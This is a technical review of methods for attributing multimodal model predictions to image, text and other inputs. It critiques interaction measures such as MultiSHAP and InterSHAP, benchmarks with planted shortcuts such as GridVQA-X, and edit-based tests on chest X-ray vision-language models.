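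*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu et al., 2022) uses derivatives to find interactions. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to one word, such as "birds", adds up the gradient's components, and measures how that sum changes with each part of the image. In an additive model, the sum would not change. The other three of its four stages score the features of each modality, show which inputs activate the network's internal features (along with similar cases from the dataset), and fit a sparse linear model from those features to the prediction. MultiViz thus explains single predictions mainly through features and pairs of features, with some use of the wider dataset.

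These second derivatives can miss interactions, so Liang and colleagues go too far in claiming that they are necessary and sufficient to detect them. The function that returns the smaller of two inputs is not additive, yet its second derivative is zero everywhere except where the inputs are equal. Many networks are built from straight-line segments and can have the same problem.

MultiSHAP uses finite changes instead. For each patch $i$ and token $j$, Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, take a set $S$ of other units and compute

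$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

This is the interaction from the pneumonia example, calculated for one patch and one word when the units in $S$ are already present. Averaging over many choices of $S$ gives a table of interactions for one prediction. The synergy ratio, a summary score, is the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. Wang and Wang average it over a dataset.

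The ratio measures the balance of positive and negative interactions, not their size, so a model whose only interaction is tiny and positive would score 1. It also doesn't show whether a prediction is right. Wang and Wang report a ratio of 0.41 for a correct answer and 0.62 for a wrong one. Their formula gives each size of $S$ equal total weight, but their printed algorithm samples uniformly from all subsets, most of which are medium-sized. The text also mentions sampling by size, so anyone who reuses the method should record which version they ran.

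InterSHAP, by Wenderoth and colleagues, measures interactions between whole modalities. According to *MSCR* (2026), it subtracts a modality's interactions from its Shapley value to get the modality's main effect, then reports the interactions as a share of the model's total behaviour, for single predictions or a whole dataset. In the pneumonia example, this share is 25% when computed on probabilities. *MSCR* says the score ranges from 0 to 1, but *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* allows negative values when modalities overlap.

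The worked example in the brain tumour paper also contains an arithmetic error. The log-risk is 0.4 with a tissue slide alone, 0.6 with gene activity alone and 1.05 with both. The interaction is therefore 0.05, or 4.8% of the total, but the paper gives 2.4% because it adds half the interaction to the slide's main effect.

### Information in the data

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, starts from the data. It divides the information that two modalities provide about an outcome into four parts: redundant information, which both provide ($R$), information unique to each ($U_1$ and $U_2$), and synergistic information, which only the two together provide ($S$). Mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so

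$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \quad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2, \quad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

The method has three equations and four unknowns, so it needs a separate definition of redundancy. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which can give different answers. The decomposition describes a population of cases, and it describes a model only if the model's output replaces $Y$.

In the example of two fair coins whose outcome is positive when they match, all the information is synergistic. If the coins were instead copies of each other and the outcome were positive when they landed heads, all the information would be redundant. Shapley values don't distinguish these cases. If the value of a set of modalities is its mutual information with the outcome, the first modality's Shapley value is $U_1 + (R+S)/2$, which is half a bit in both cases. An interaction score does distinguish them,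 because it equals $S - R$, but it is zero both when there is no redundancy or synergy and when there are equal amounts of each.

Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) come close to this calculation in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*. They train a separate predictor for every subset of modalities and use the reduction in prediction error as the value. For ideal classifiers with a standard loss, the average value is the mutual information. Their intervals show how uncertain each modality's contribution is, which most of the methods above do not. But retraining measures the information available in the data, much of which a particular model may not use.

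| Method | What it scores | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | Patches and tokens, summed by modality | One prediction, or a dataset by averaging |
| EMAP | The effect of removing all cross-modal interactions | A model's performance on a dataset |
| DIME | Features, separately for the additive and interaction parts | One prediction |
| MultiViz | Features and pairs of features | One prediction, with similar cases from the dataset |
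| MultiSHAP | Interactions between patches and tokens | One prediction, or a dataset by averaging |
| InterSHAP | Modalities and their interactions | One prediction or a dataset |
| Partial information decomposition | Redundant, unique and synergistic information | A dataset |

### When a score for each modality is enough

Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that researchers should stop using single-modality explanations for multimodal models because these explanations leave out how one modality influences another. In his main example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a clinical note, although the X-ray shows no sign of it. The model relies on the phrase "common cold" and ignores the X-ray, but separate explanations highlight the lungs on the X-ray and several words in the note, so the model seems to have used both.

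The separate explanations are misleading because people often scale heat map colours within each image, which makes even negligible scores look bright and can hide the shortcut. The explanations don't miss an interaction, since a model that ignores the X-ray has none. Replacing the whole X-ray would leave the output unchanged, and a simple score for each modality would reveal the shortcut. The example is a good reason to put all modalities on one scale.

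Agarwal proposes three requirements for better explanations. The first is that if replacing modality $m$ with a neutral input changes the output by $\Delta f_m$, the explanation must change by at least $\alpha_m \Delta f_m - \beta_m$, for some constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$. This rule would not catch an explanation that credits an unused image, although Agarwal says it would. When $\Delta f_m$ is zero, the rule only requires a change of at least $-\beta_m$, which every explanation meets. The rule also needs an upper limit on how much the explanation can change.

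His second requirement is that keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should preserve the output, and removing them should change it substantially. A correct explanation would fail this test when two modalities carry the same information, since removing either one alone changes nothing. The third is that small changes to the input should cause only small changes in the explanation. This is reasonable, but an explanation that never changed would pass.

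His broader argument is strongest where the task depends on combining modalities. Hessel and Lee found that removing the interactions from LXMERT's predictions reduced its accuracy on one set of questions about pictures from 70.3% to 40.5%. One score for the image and one for the text cannot adequately describe such a model. Hessel and Lee also tested seven other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of posts with pictures. In six of them, removing the interactions made almost no difference to the best model's performance. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also reports small interaction shares, with InterSHAP scores of 1.3% to 2.5% on hospital data and 5.8% to 7.3% on humour detection, even though the higher figure in each pair comes from a method designed to increase interaction.

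If a model is additive, each modality makes the same contribution whether or not the other is present, so a score for each is a complete account at the level of modalities. If a model with two modalities is not additive, their ranking may depend on how the interaction is divided between them. When their separate effects differ by more than the absolute value of the interaction, the ranking stays the same under any division. Otherwise, the interaction needs its own score. In the pneumonia example, the difference and the interaction are both 0.10 in probability, so giving the whole interaction to the text would produce a tie. In log-odds, the difference is 0.44 and the interaction is 0.94, so the text could rank first.

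This check should be done case by case, because averages can hide exceptions. Interactions clearly helped in only one of the seven tasks, and removing them there lowered the overall score by only 2.4 points but changed 14.5% of the predictions. Agarwal is therefore right to object to separate heat maps, but one score per modality is adequate when the claim is about overall reliance and the interactions are too small to change the answer.

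### Settings to fix and record

A causal reference can agree with one set of choices and disagree with another. Researchers should therefore fix the following before they see how the attributions compare with it, and repeat the analysis with any reasonable alternatives:

- The exact model, the output it explains and the scale, such as probability or log-odds.
- The unit for each modality and the number of units. Where possible, each unit should correspond to a variable in the reference. If the reference refers to the volume of a brain region, pixel scores need a rule for combining them into that region.
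- The baseline for each modality and the value function, including whether replacement values depend on the inputs that remain.
- The treatment of cases with a missing modality, since some baselines give credit to data that nobody collected.
- The method and software version, the number of subsets or reference cases, how the software samples them, and the random seed.
- The rule for adding scores within a modality and across patients, with the signed scores kept. A modality that raises the risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest has a net average of zero.
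- Whether interactions have their own score or the method divides them among the modalities, and in what proportions.
- Which cases the analysis includes, and whether it includes the model's wrong predictions.

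## Testing attributions on models with planted mechanisms

Recording every setting makes an attribution reproducible, but it doesn't show that the attribution is correct. People compute attributions because they don't know which features a trained model relies on, so they usually have no correct answer to compare against. To test an attribution method, researchers can plant a known dependence in the training data and check whether the method recovers it from the trained model.

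### Plant, train, verify, score

In a planted test, researchers build a dataset in which they know what determines the outcome, train a model on it, confirm by intervention that the model learned the dependence, and only then score the explanation.

The third step, checking whether the model relies on the planted feature, is easy to skip. Suppose researchers stamp a small logo on the X-rays of some patients with pneumonia, train a model, and get a heat map that highlights the lungs. The attribution method may have missed the logo, or the model may have ignored it because the lungs were enough for the diagnosis, in which case the heat map is correct. To find out, the researchers can erase the logo from X-rays that have it and add it to X-rays of healthy patients. If the prediction changes with the logo in both tests, the model depends on it. They should also alter the lungs and leave the logo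 alone, because a model can depend on both.

The check has to cover individual predictions as well as the average. If erasing the logo changes 80% of the predictions, a heat map that doesn't highlight the logo could be correct for the other 20%.

A method that highlights every logo would get a perfect score on a model that relies on logos, even if its output didn't depend on the model at all. Training a second model with the same architecture on data where the logo is uninformative shows whether the attribution changes when the model's behaviour does.

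### Two models that answer the same questions differently

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare et al., 2026) applies this design to questions about pictures. Each picture is a sparse or dense grid of coloured shapes. A typical question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?", where the red squares are the targets and the blue circle is the anchor. Harder questions have two or three anchors, so the model has to combine several directions. Some questions identify objects by colour or shape alone, and some ask for a yes or no instead of a count. Others involve no directions, such as "Are there more red circles than blue pentagons?"

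The dataset has two versions. In the shortcut version, no red square lies outside the region that the question describes, so a model can always get the right answer by counting all the red squares and ignoring "left of the blue circle". In the pure version, the generator adds red squares on the wrong side of the circle, and the same shortcut gives the right answer only 36% of the time. For questions with several anchors, the generator also adds squares that meet all but one of the conditions. In dense pictures with two anchors, a model that ignored either anchor would get only about 16% or 17% of the counts right.

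Belsare and colleagues trained one model on each version, both with the MDETR architecture, which links phrases to objects in an image. Both models first learned to draw boxes around the objects a question mentions, and then to answer the question. The pure model reached 100% accuracy in 37 of 38 groups of questions and 98% in the other.

The shortcut model got 100% on its own kind of picture but 49% on the pure pictures, where the shortcut no longer works. Averaged over the published groups, its accuracy on the pure pictures was 96% for questions without directions, which the shortcut doesn't affect, 11% for counting questions with directions, and 53% for yes-or-no questions with directions. The 53% is about what one would expect from a model that answers yes whenever it finds a matching object anywhere.

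This is good evidence that the shortcut model does not handle directions properly, but it doesn't quite establish that the model uses only the planted shortcut. If every pure picture had a red square on the wrong side, a model that counted every red square would always count too high. The shortcut model still got between 8% and 36% of these counts right in sparse pictures. Some pictures may have lacked a misplaced square, or the model may sometimes have done something else. A more direct check would be to move a red square from one side of the circle to the other and see whether the answer stays the same.

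### The scores

The explanations came from five of the methods in the previous section. DIME, MultiSHAP and MultiViz produce heat maps, and EMAP and InterSHAP give a score for the amount of interaction between the image and the question. Belsare and colleagues measured how much of each heat map $h$ fell on the targets and anchors $M$:

$$\text{relevance mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} |h(p)|}{\sum_{p} |h(p)|}.$$

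They also measured overlap, which is the area that the highlighted and correct regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

MultiViz had a relevance mass of about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP scored higher on the shortcut model (0.689) than on the pure model (0.616). On counting questions that specify both colour and shape, the pure model's interaction scores fell as the number of anchors rose from one to three, from 0.821 to 0.673 for EMAP and from 0.921 to 0.629 for InterSHAP. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. Belsare and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to capture how multimodal models combine their inputs and can't distinguish reasoning from a shortcut.

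### Does the argument hold?

The relevance mass figures closely match the averages for sparse pictures with each model explained on its own dataset, so the models and the pictures changed together. A model that counts every red square should have a heat map that highlights them all. In the shortcut pictures, all of these squares are targets, so a faithful map would put most of its mass in the right place and miss only the anchor. The pure pictures also contain red squares on the wrong side, and any mass on them lowers the score. MultiSHAP could therefore score higher on the shortcut model without any bias toward shortcuts. Comparing both models on the pure pictures is a fairer test, and Belsare and colleagues did include a condition with the shortcut model on those pictures.

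MultiViz's matching averages are weaker evidence than they look, both for the same reason and because they hide differences between the models on particular question types. On yes-or-no questions that identify shapes relative to two anchors, its mass was 0.38 for the pure model and 0.52 for the shortcut model. On counting questions about shapes with one anchor, the difference was about as large in the other direction. A method that ignored the model entirely could produce these differences from the change of pictures alone, but the averages don't show that MultiViz ignores the model.

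A more basic problem concerns the objects that are neither targets nor anchors, which Belsare and colleagues call distractors. They claim to prove that altering a distractor has no effect on the answer $y$, writing

$$P(y \mid do(o_d \to o_d')) = P(y)$$

for a change from distractor $o_d$ to $o_d'$. They infer that any explanation that credits a distractor is unfaithful. The equation is true for some changes, such as turning a red square on the wrong side green. It is false for others. Moving that square to the left of the blue circle adds one to the correct count.

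Even where the equation holds, it describes the correct answer to the question, and a model can respond to things that don't affect that answer. A model that reasons properly also has to inspect the red squares on the wrong side before it can exclude them. MultiSHAP masks many combinations of inputs, including some that hide the blue circle. Without the circle, the pure model might count all the red squares, and the ones on the wrong side would then deserve some credit. Belsare and colleagues treat this credit as an error by MultiSHAP. It may be, but showing that would require deleting those squares under the same masks and recording the model's output.

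The interpretation of EMAP's 60% has a similar weakness. Belsare and colleagues say that EMAP "hallucinates synergy" on the shortcut model, and at one point they call the shortcut unimodal. But the model needs the question to know what to count and the image to count it. Suppose one picture has three red squares and one blue circle, and another has one red square and three blue circles. The shortcut model answers 3 and 1 when asked about red squares, and 1 and 3 when asked about blue circles. Its answers average 2 for each picture and for each question, so the best additive model always answers 2. All the variation in the shortcut model's answers comes from interaction, so a high interaction score is correct.

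The falling scores are evidence against EMAP and InterSHAP only if interaction has to rise with the number of anchors. Belsare and colleagues assume that it does, but extra conditions can make a question harder without making the answer depend more on the combination of modalities. Suppose an image contains three lamps, each on or off with equal probability, and a model always answers correctly. Easy questions ask whether one particular lamp is on, and hard questions ask whether two particular lamps are both on. If all questions of each kind are equally common, interaction between image and question accounts for 67% of the variance in the answers to the easy questions and 44% for the hard ones. The image alone explains more of the variance in the hard answers because the number of lit lamps predicts whether two particular lamps are both on better than it predicts whether one is.

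GridVQA-X gives firmer evidence on simple questions, such as how many red circles there are. These questions have no anchors, and a model with perfect accuracy has to find the circles. In sparse pictures, the overlap with the correct objects was 0.71 for MultiSHAP, 0.29 for DIME and 0.08 for MultiViz. MultiViz uses gradients, which may pick out edges rather than whole objects, so its low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that it highlights the wrong objects. Still, anyone who wants to map the relevant objects has reason to prefer MultiSHAP. DIME's relevance mass rose from 0.27 in sparse pictures to 0.41 in dense ones, but its overlap barely changed, so the rise probably reflects the larger area that the correct objects cover.

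### Finding the modality behind a prediction

Hasić and colleagues planted simpler mechanisms and got much more favourable results, at least for their own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA). CMA uses generative models to propose small edits to the image and text, and keeps the edits that change the predicted class. It then runs the model being explained on all four combinations of original and edited image and text, and splits the change in the log-odds of the original class into an image effect, a text effect and an interaction, as in the pneumonia example.

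The first test used coloured images of handwritten digits, each paired with a text record containing a number independent of the one in the image. Hasić and colleagues trained an image-biased classifier to predict the number in the image, a text-biased classifier to predict the number in the text, and a balanced classifier to predict both. The classifiers reached 95.4%, 100% and 95.0% accuracy, respectively, which was impossible without using the modality that contained the answer. The researchers tested each attribution method on 100 inputs for each biased classifier and counted a hit when the method gave that modality the largest share.

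The second test planted shortcuts. A small mark in the corner of 2% of the digit images indicated the digit 0, and in the text of another 2%, a line naming a site indicated the digit. A more realistic version trained a model to label 2,182 chest X-ray studies with written reports as normal or abnormal. In 6% of the studies, about 130, a hospital marker on the image indicated the abnormal label.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts, using inputs where the shortcut contradicted the rest of the evidence. The model followed the corner mark in 83% of cases, the site line in 77% and the hospital marker in 97%. They scored the explanations only on cases where the model had followed the shortcut, so no method lost points for missing a mark the model had ignored. This filter probably also makes the test easier, because it removes cases where the mark influenced the prediction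 without deciding it.

Detection means telling shortcut cases from clean ones. Hasić and colleagues measured how unusual each case's modality contributions were compared with those in a reference group. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Localization is the overlap between the highlighted region and the planted mark. Among the attribution methods, Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from altered inputs, and EAGLE searches for image regions that are sufficient and necessary for an output.

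| Method | Hits, image-biased | Hits, text-biased | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Localization, digit image | Localization, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
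| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 0.985 | 1.000 | none | none |
| CMA | 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The hit rates show why a planted test needs more than one model. Input×Gradient would look excellent if tested only on the image-biased classifier, but on the text-biased classifier it still assigns 77% of the attribution to the image and is nearly always wrong. MM-SHAP has the opposite problem, assigning 55% to the text even when the text has nothing to do with the label. This fits the concern in the previous section that absolute scores from many irrelevant tokens can add up, though the test doesn't identify the cause.

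InterSHAP did as well as CMA at identifying the modality and detecting shortcuts. The difference between 0.987 and 0.985 is meaningless here because each group had at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray inputs before filtering. The perfect X-ray score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a method that flags only 80% of shortcut cases in the long run would still flag ten out of ten about 11% of the time.

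CMA's advantage over InterSHAP is localization, which InterSHAP doesn't attempt. But the test suits CMA well, because CMA searches for small edits that change the prediction, and in every shortcut case left after filtering, a small mark decided the prediction. CMA might do less well if the model relied on a faint texture across the whole image, or if several marks carried the same information and removing just one didn't change the prediction.

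Detection also depended on the shortcut being unusual. On clean X-ray cases, the text received 72% of the attribution and the image 19%. With the hospital marker, the image's share rose to 78%, which made the case stand out. The text shortcut was harder to detect, and CMA flagged 74% of those cases at a threshold that flagged all the image shortcuts and no clean cases. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that CMA may miss common shortcuts, since a shortcut that affects most of the reference group will look normal.

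When Hasić and colleagues gradually corrupted one modality of the balanced classifier's input, that modality's share of the attribution fell towards zero. This shows that CMA responds to the input, but the share was bound to end at zero because a fully corrupted modality is identical in all four combinations and can't contribute anything. They therefore describe the result as evidence of sensitivity, not faithfulness.

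### Why the two verdicts differ

The papers mostly test different methods on different tasks. GridVQA-X omits CMA, and the comparison by Hasić and colleagues omits DIME, MultiSHAP and EMAP. Identifying which of two modalities contains the answer is also easier than showing how a model combines them. Both models in GridVQA-X need the image and the question, so a modality score can't tell the models apart, however accurate it is. CMA's detection method would probably not help either, because the GridVQA-X shortcut is available in every training picture and relying on it would be typical.

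Only MultiViz and InterSHAP appear in both papers. MultiViz is weak in both, although on the digit images it located the corner mark better than any method except CMA. The papers seem to conflict on InterSHAP, which fails in GridVQA-X and is nearly perfect in the other paper. But it fails in GridVQA-X mainly because it gives lower scores to questions with more anchors, and the lamp example shows that this can be correct. The results are compatible with InterSHAP reliably measuring each modality's contribution, but they don't establish how well it measures interaction.

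### Simulated genes with known effects

Biologists use planted mechanisms on a much larger scale to test whether a method can find the few genes that affect a disease among thousands that do not. The supplement to *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, by Meng, Sun and colleagues, describes simulations with 26,000 measurements of gene activity or 350,000 SNPs, which are single-letter differences in DNA. In samples of 1,000 or 5,000 people, 20, 100 or 500 of these variables affected the outcome. The effects followed seven patterns, including straight lines, waves and interactions. The measure was recall, the percentage of causal variables that a method ranked near the top.

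Recall was measured mainly on the top 2% of ranked features, which is 520 genes or 7,000 SNPs, so a random ranking would have a recall of 2% on average. Recall ignores false positives, so a method that found all 20 causal SNPs would have perfect recall even though 6,980 of its 7,000 selections were wrong. LIME, occlusion and a related removal method were too slow to run on the SNPs, so the SNP comparison leaves them out.

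*A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection* found that EAR-FS and GRACES, two methods that select variables during training, performed best overall. GRACES was the most robust but needed much more computation. Classical methods remained competitive when there were few causal variables with nearly linear effects. The paper concludes that methods applied after training, such as DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and LIME, are more useful for auditing a model than for choosing variables.

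Low recall doesn't show that these methods describe the network incorrectly. A network trained on 1,000 people may never learn most of 500 weak effects, and a faithful attribution would then miss them too. *Deep interpretability for GWAS* (2020) simulated data with 10 causal SNPs among 10,000 and counted the 10 SNPs that DeepLIFT scored highest as its findings. DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on a case with its activity on a baseline. Two trained models had similar prediction errors on new data, 0.25 and 0.31, but DeepLIFT found different numbers of causal SNPs in them. The difference must come from what the networks had learned or from how well DeepLIFT described each of them, and we can't determine which from recall alone. *Interpretable deep neural network identifies robust biomarkers for diseases with mechanistic insights* also reports that different methods often selected different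 variables even when their predictive accuracy was similar.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing each planted causal variable in the trained network's input and recording which ones affect the output. Recall among the variables that affect the output tests the attribution method, and recall among all the planted variables tests the whole process of learning and attribution. Reporting both would show where the process fails. The benchmark's simulations also handle gene activity and SNPs separately, so they test attribution only within each modality.

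Independent simulated variables can make the task too easy. *Explainable deep transfer learning model for disease risk prediction* used real genotypes from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and simulated only the outcome. Four of ten genes affected the outcome, two through additive effects, one through interactions between pairs of variants and one through a cosine function. Real genotypes preserve the correlations between neighbouring variants, so a network can predict well from a variant next to the causal one. An attribution to that neighbour would be faithful to the network but wrong about the cause. Exposing a weak method doesn't always require this complexity, though. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) found that many neural methods failed even on simple synthetic data with non-linear signals.

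The method under test should also not have access to the planted mechanism. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) evaluates a new attribution method on simulated cells. The task is to predict how far each cell has developed, and the correct attributions are to a known set of controlling genes. The method receives the gene regulation network as an input and uses it to order the genes. One of the measures then gives credit based on each gene's role in that same network. The test can show that the method uses a correct network well, but comparing it with methods that don't receive the network is unfair. Repeating the test with some of the network's arrows missing or reversed would be informative, since biologists rarely have a complete network.

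### From test models to natural ones

A method that passes a planted test can still fail on a model trained for practical use. Planted mechanisms tend to be strong, compact and separate from everything else, whereas a practical model may combine hundreds of weak, overlapping signals. In GridVQA-X, Qwen3-VL-30B, a general vision-language model, got only 20% to 34% of the counts right on sparse pictures when questions specified colour, shape and direction, while the pure model got 100%. Qwen evidently doesn't answer these questions in the same way, so a method that describes the pure model correctly might misdescribe Qwen.

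Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 published dermatology cases. The text's average share rose from 30% for the shortest descriptions to 53% for the longest. They say that CMA correctly measured a shift towards the text. That is plausible, because longer descriptions usually contain more information, but nobody knows what the correct shares were. A method that gave longer texts a larger share just because of their length would show the same trend.

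A correct attribution also doesn't show that a model has learned how the world works. CMA correctly highlighted the hospital marker, because the model relied on it, but the marker has no effect on anyone's lungs. When a network recovers the causal genes in a simulation, the result shows that the network and the attribution method can recover the kind of equations the researchers wrote from that amount of data. It doesn't show what a network trained on real patients has learned.

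Researchers can narrow the gap by planting the mechanism in the data they intend to study and training the architecture they intend to use. They can then weaken the planted signal, spread it over a larger area or duplicate it in another modality, and report when the attribution method begins to fail. For the memory clinic, they could add an artificial signal to real brain scans and a matching signal to the spinal-fluid results, then check whether the method shows that the model can use either one.

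## Testing attributions by intervening on models trained on real data

Nobody built a known mechanism into the memory clinic's model, so there is none to check its attributions against. But anyone who can run the model can change an input and record how the output changes. If the scan has a large positive score, but swapping it for a healthy scan barely lowers the predicted risk, either the attribution is wrong or the swap didn't test what the attribution measures. Such a test gives ground truth about the model, but only for the specific change the researchers made.

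The test must also be able to fail. Occlusion scores the scan by replacing it with a baseline, so a test that makes the same replacement will always agree with the score. A more useful test makes a change that the attribution method didn't use, or checks a conclusion that readers would draw from the score, such as whether the prediction would change if a medical test were missing.

### Deleting inputs

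A deletion test removes the highest-scored inputs first and records the output as more of them disappear. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define the deletion score as

$$V_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} p(x_{-q}),$$

where $x_{-q}$ is the image after a reference value has replaced the top-ranked fraction $q$ of its pixels, $Q$ is the set of fractions tested, and $p$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a low score is better. An insertion test keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a high score is better.

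Removing parts of the input at random also lowers the model's output, so the deletion score needs a baseline. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026), which explains a model that uses text, audio and video, compares its deletion curves with curves from five random deletion orders.

The main weakness of deletion is that it can lower the output by making the input unrealistic, rather than by removing evidence the model used. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the deletions. But this produces a different model, which may have learned to use whatever remains. ROAD fills the holes with estimated values instead of retraining, because the shape of a hole can reveal the class. For example, if a method always deletes a heart-shaped area from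 X-rays of patients with heart disease, the outline alone reveals the diagnosis.

Unrealistic inputs can also make a bad attribution look good. Zhang and McMillan wrote a program that searches for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. It beat every other method on that score, but its maps were fragmented and noisy, and it could even obtain the target class from an all-black image. When they disabled the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the original image, about 80% of the insertion score remained in two convolutional networks, so the selected pixels were producing the right class through other channels. Most attribution methods don't optimise the score directly, but trying ten methods and keeping the one that scores best is a mild form of the same optimisation.

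*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, and requires the model's training to have included those interventions. By this standard, removing a whole modality is a fair test of a model trained with missing modalities, but blacking out pixels usually isn't.

Realistic inputs don't solve the separate problem of redundancy. In the first section's example, the scan and the spinal-fluid test carried the same information, so deleting either one left the output unchanged, but deleting both would lower it by 0.20. Researchers should therefore delete groups of modalities as well as single ones. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that most of its models still answered questions about a video accurately without the video, by inferring the answer from the audio. This doesn't show that they ignored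 the video when they had it. A suppressor such as the calibration record can also pass a deletion test without being a sign of disease.

### Replacing inputs with realistic alternatives

Researchers can avoid leaving holes in the input by replacing the removed value with a plausible one, but the result then depends on the replacement, just as an attribution depends on its baseline. For example, replacing a low memory score with the clinic's average may lower the predicted risk much more than replacing it with the average for patients with similar scans. Both replacements are reasonable, so researchers have to state which one they used when they report the effect.

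A replacement can also contradict the other modalities, for example when researchers swap an image's caption for a different one. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) treats such "foils" separately from deletion. Foils show which modality has more influence when the two conflict, which may differ from how much each contributes when they agree.

Generative models can make more precise edits, as they did for the planted shortcuts in the previous section, but real images have no planted mark to remove. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with boxes that experts had drawn around abnormalities. A box marks the evidence a radiologist would use, but the model may rely on something else, so they used edits to decide which boxes could serve as ground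 truth.

They turned the marked findings from three public datasets into 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" and put them to six vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. A case had to pass three checks:

1. The model answered the original question correctly.
2. The answer flipped when RadEdit, an image generator for X-rays, removed the finding from inside the box.
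3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit edited everything outside the box, once to remove the same finding and once to remove any abnormality.

Testing six models gave 37,020 pairs of model and question. After excluding wrong answers and those that failed an editing check, only 1,880 pairs (about 5%) remained when the models answered directly, and 2,060 (about 6%) when they reasoned step by step first. About 51% of the direct answers were wrong, and another 44% were right but failed an editing check. An expert's box is therefore a poor guide to what these models depend on, even when they answer correctly.

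### How the methods scored on the surviving X-rays

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing attribution methods and their own, MedFocus. MedFocus blacks out anatomical regions, such as the left lung, and selects the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. The table gives results for direct answers. Overlap is defined as in the GridVQA-X tests, with the expert's boxes as the correct regions, and precision is the share of the highlighted area inside those boxes. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention use gradients to weight a network's internal activity.

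| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDR-CXR | Overlap, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Precision, VinDR-CXR | Precision, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 9% | 20% | 45% | 12% | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 9% | 13% | 46% | 15% | 34% |
| Occlusion | 22% | 14% | 21% | 60% | 22% | 44% |
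| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% | 65% | 16% | 41% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that no existing method reliably identifies the evidence behind the models' answers. That is fair if the aim is to outline the evidence, but the overlap scores need careful interpretation. Gradient-weighted attention captured almost 100% of the expert regions, apparently by highlighting nearly the whole image. Its overlap scores are therefore roughly what a useless map would get, yet they are higher than occlusion's on two of the three datasets.

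Occlusion's precision, however, was well above that of the near-useless map on every dataset, and above MedFocus's on two of them. Integrated gradients had only slightly better precision than the near-useless map on ImaGenome. A small highlighted area inside the box may also be correct, because the edits show only that some part of the box matters. Some of the low overlap also came from the rule for converting heat maps into boxes. Tuning its threshold raised the average overlap of integrated gradients from 13% to 26%, though MedFocus still reached 38%.

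The choice of what to replace a region with affected MedFocus's results too. On a subset of the cases, its overlap was 46% when it blacked out regions, 41% when RadEdit filled them with healthy tissue and 32% when RadEdit inserted a different disease. To check that black boxes weren't merely disrupting the model, Xiong and colleagues blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.57 with the control area blacked out and 0.22 with the selected region blacked out. This supports their interpretation, but some difference was to be expected because MedFocus had selected the region whose removal had the largest effect.

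### What the filter leaves out

The filter gives each surviving case a region that the model demonstrably needs, but at the cost of several kinds of case that matter in practice:

- Wrong answers are missing, although a doctor may need an explanation most when the model makes a mistake.
- The filter drops correct answers that rest on a shortcut outside the box. A hospital marker that decides the answer by itself would fail the second check, so the benchmark can't show whether a method would expose it.
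- Redundant evidence disappears. If signs inside and outside the box each suffice for the answer, removing either leaves it unchanged. Xiong and colleagues also note that the filter may exclude global cues, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.
- The filter discards cases where the edit changed the model's confidence without flipping its answer. It can also discard cases where RadEdit failed to remove the finding convincingly, which reveal more about RadEdit than about the model.

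The retained cases also differ from the original questions. On ImaGenome, findings that spanned more than two anatomical regions made up 28% of the questions but 45% of the retained cases. This probably favours methods that highlight large areas.

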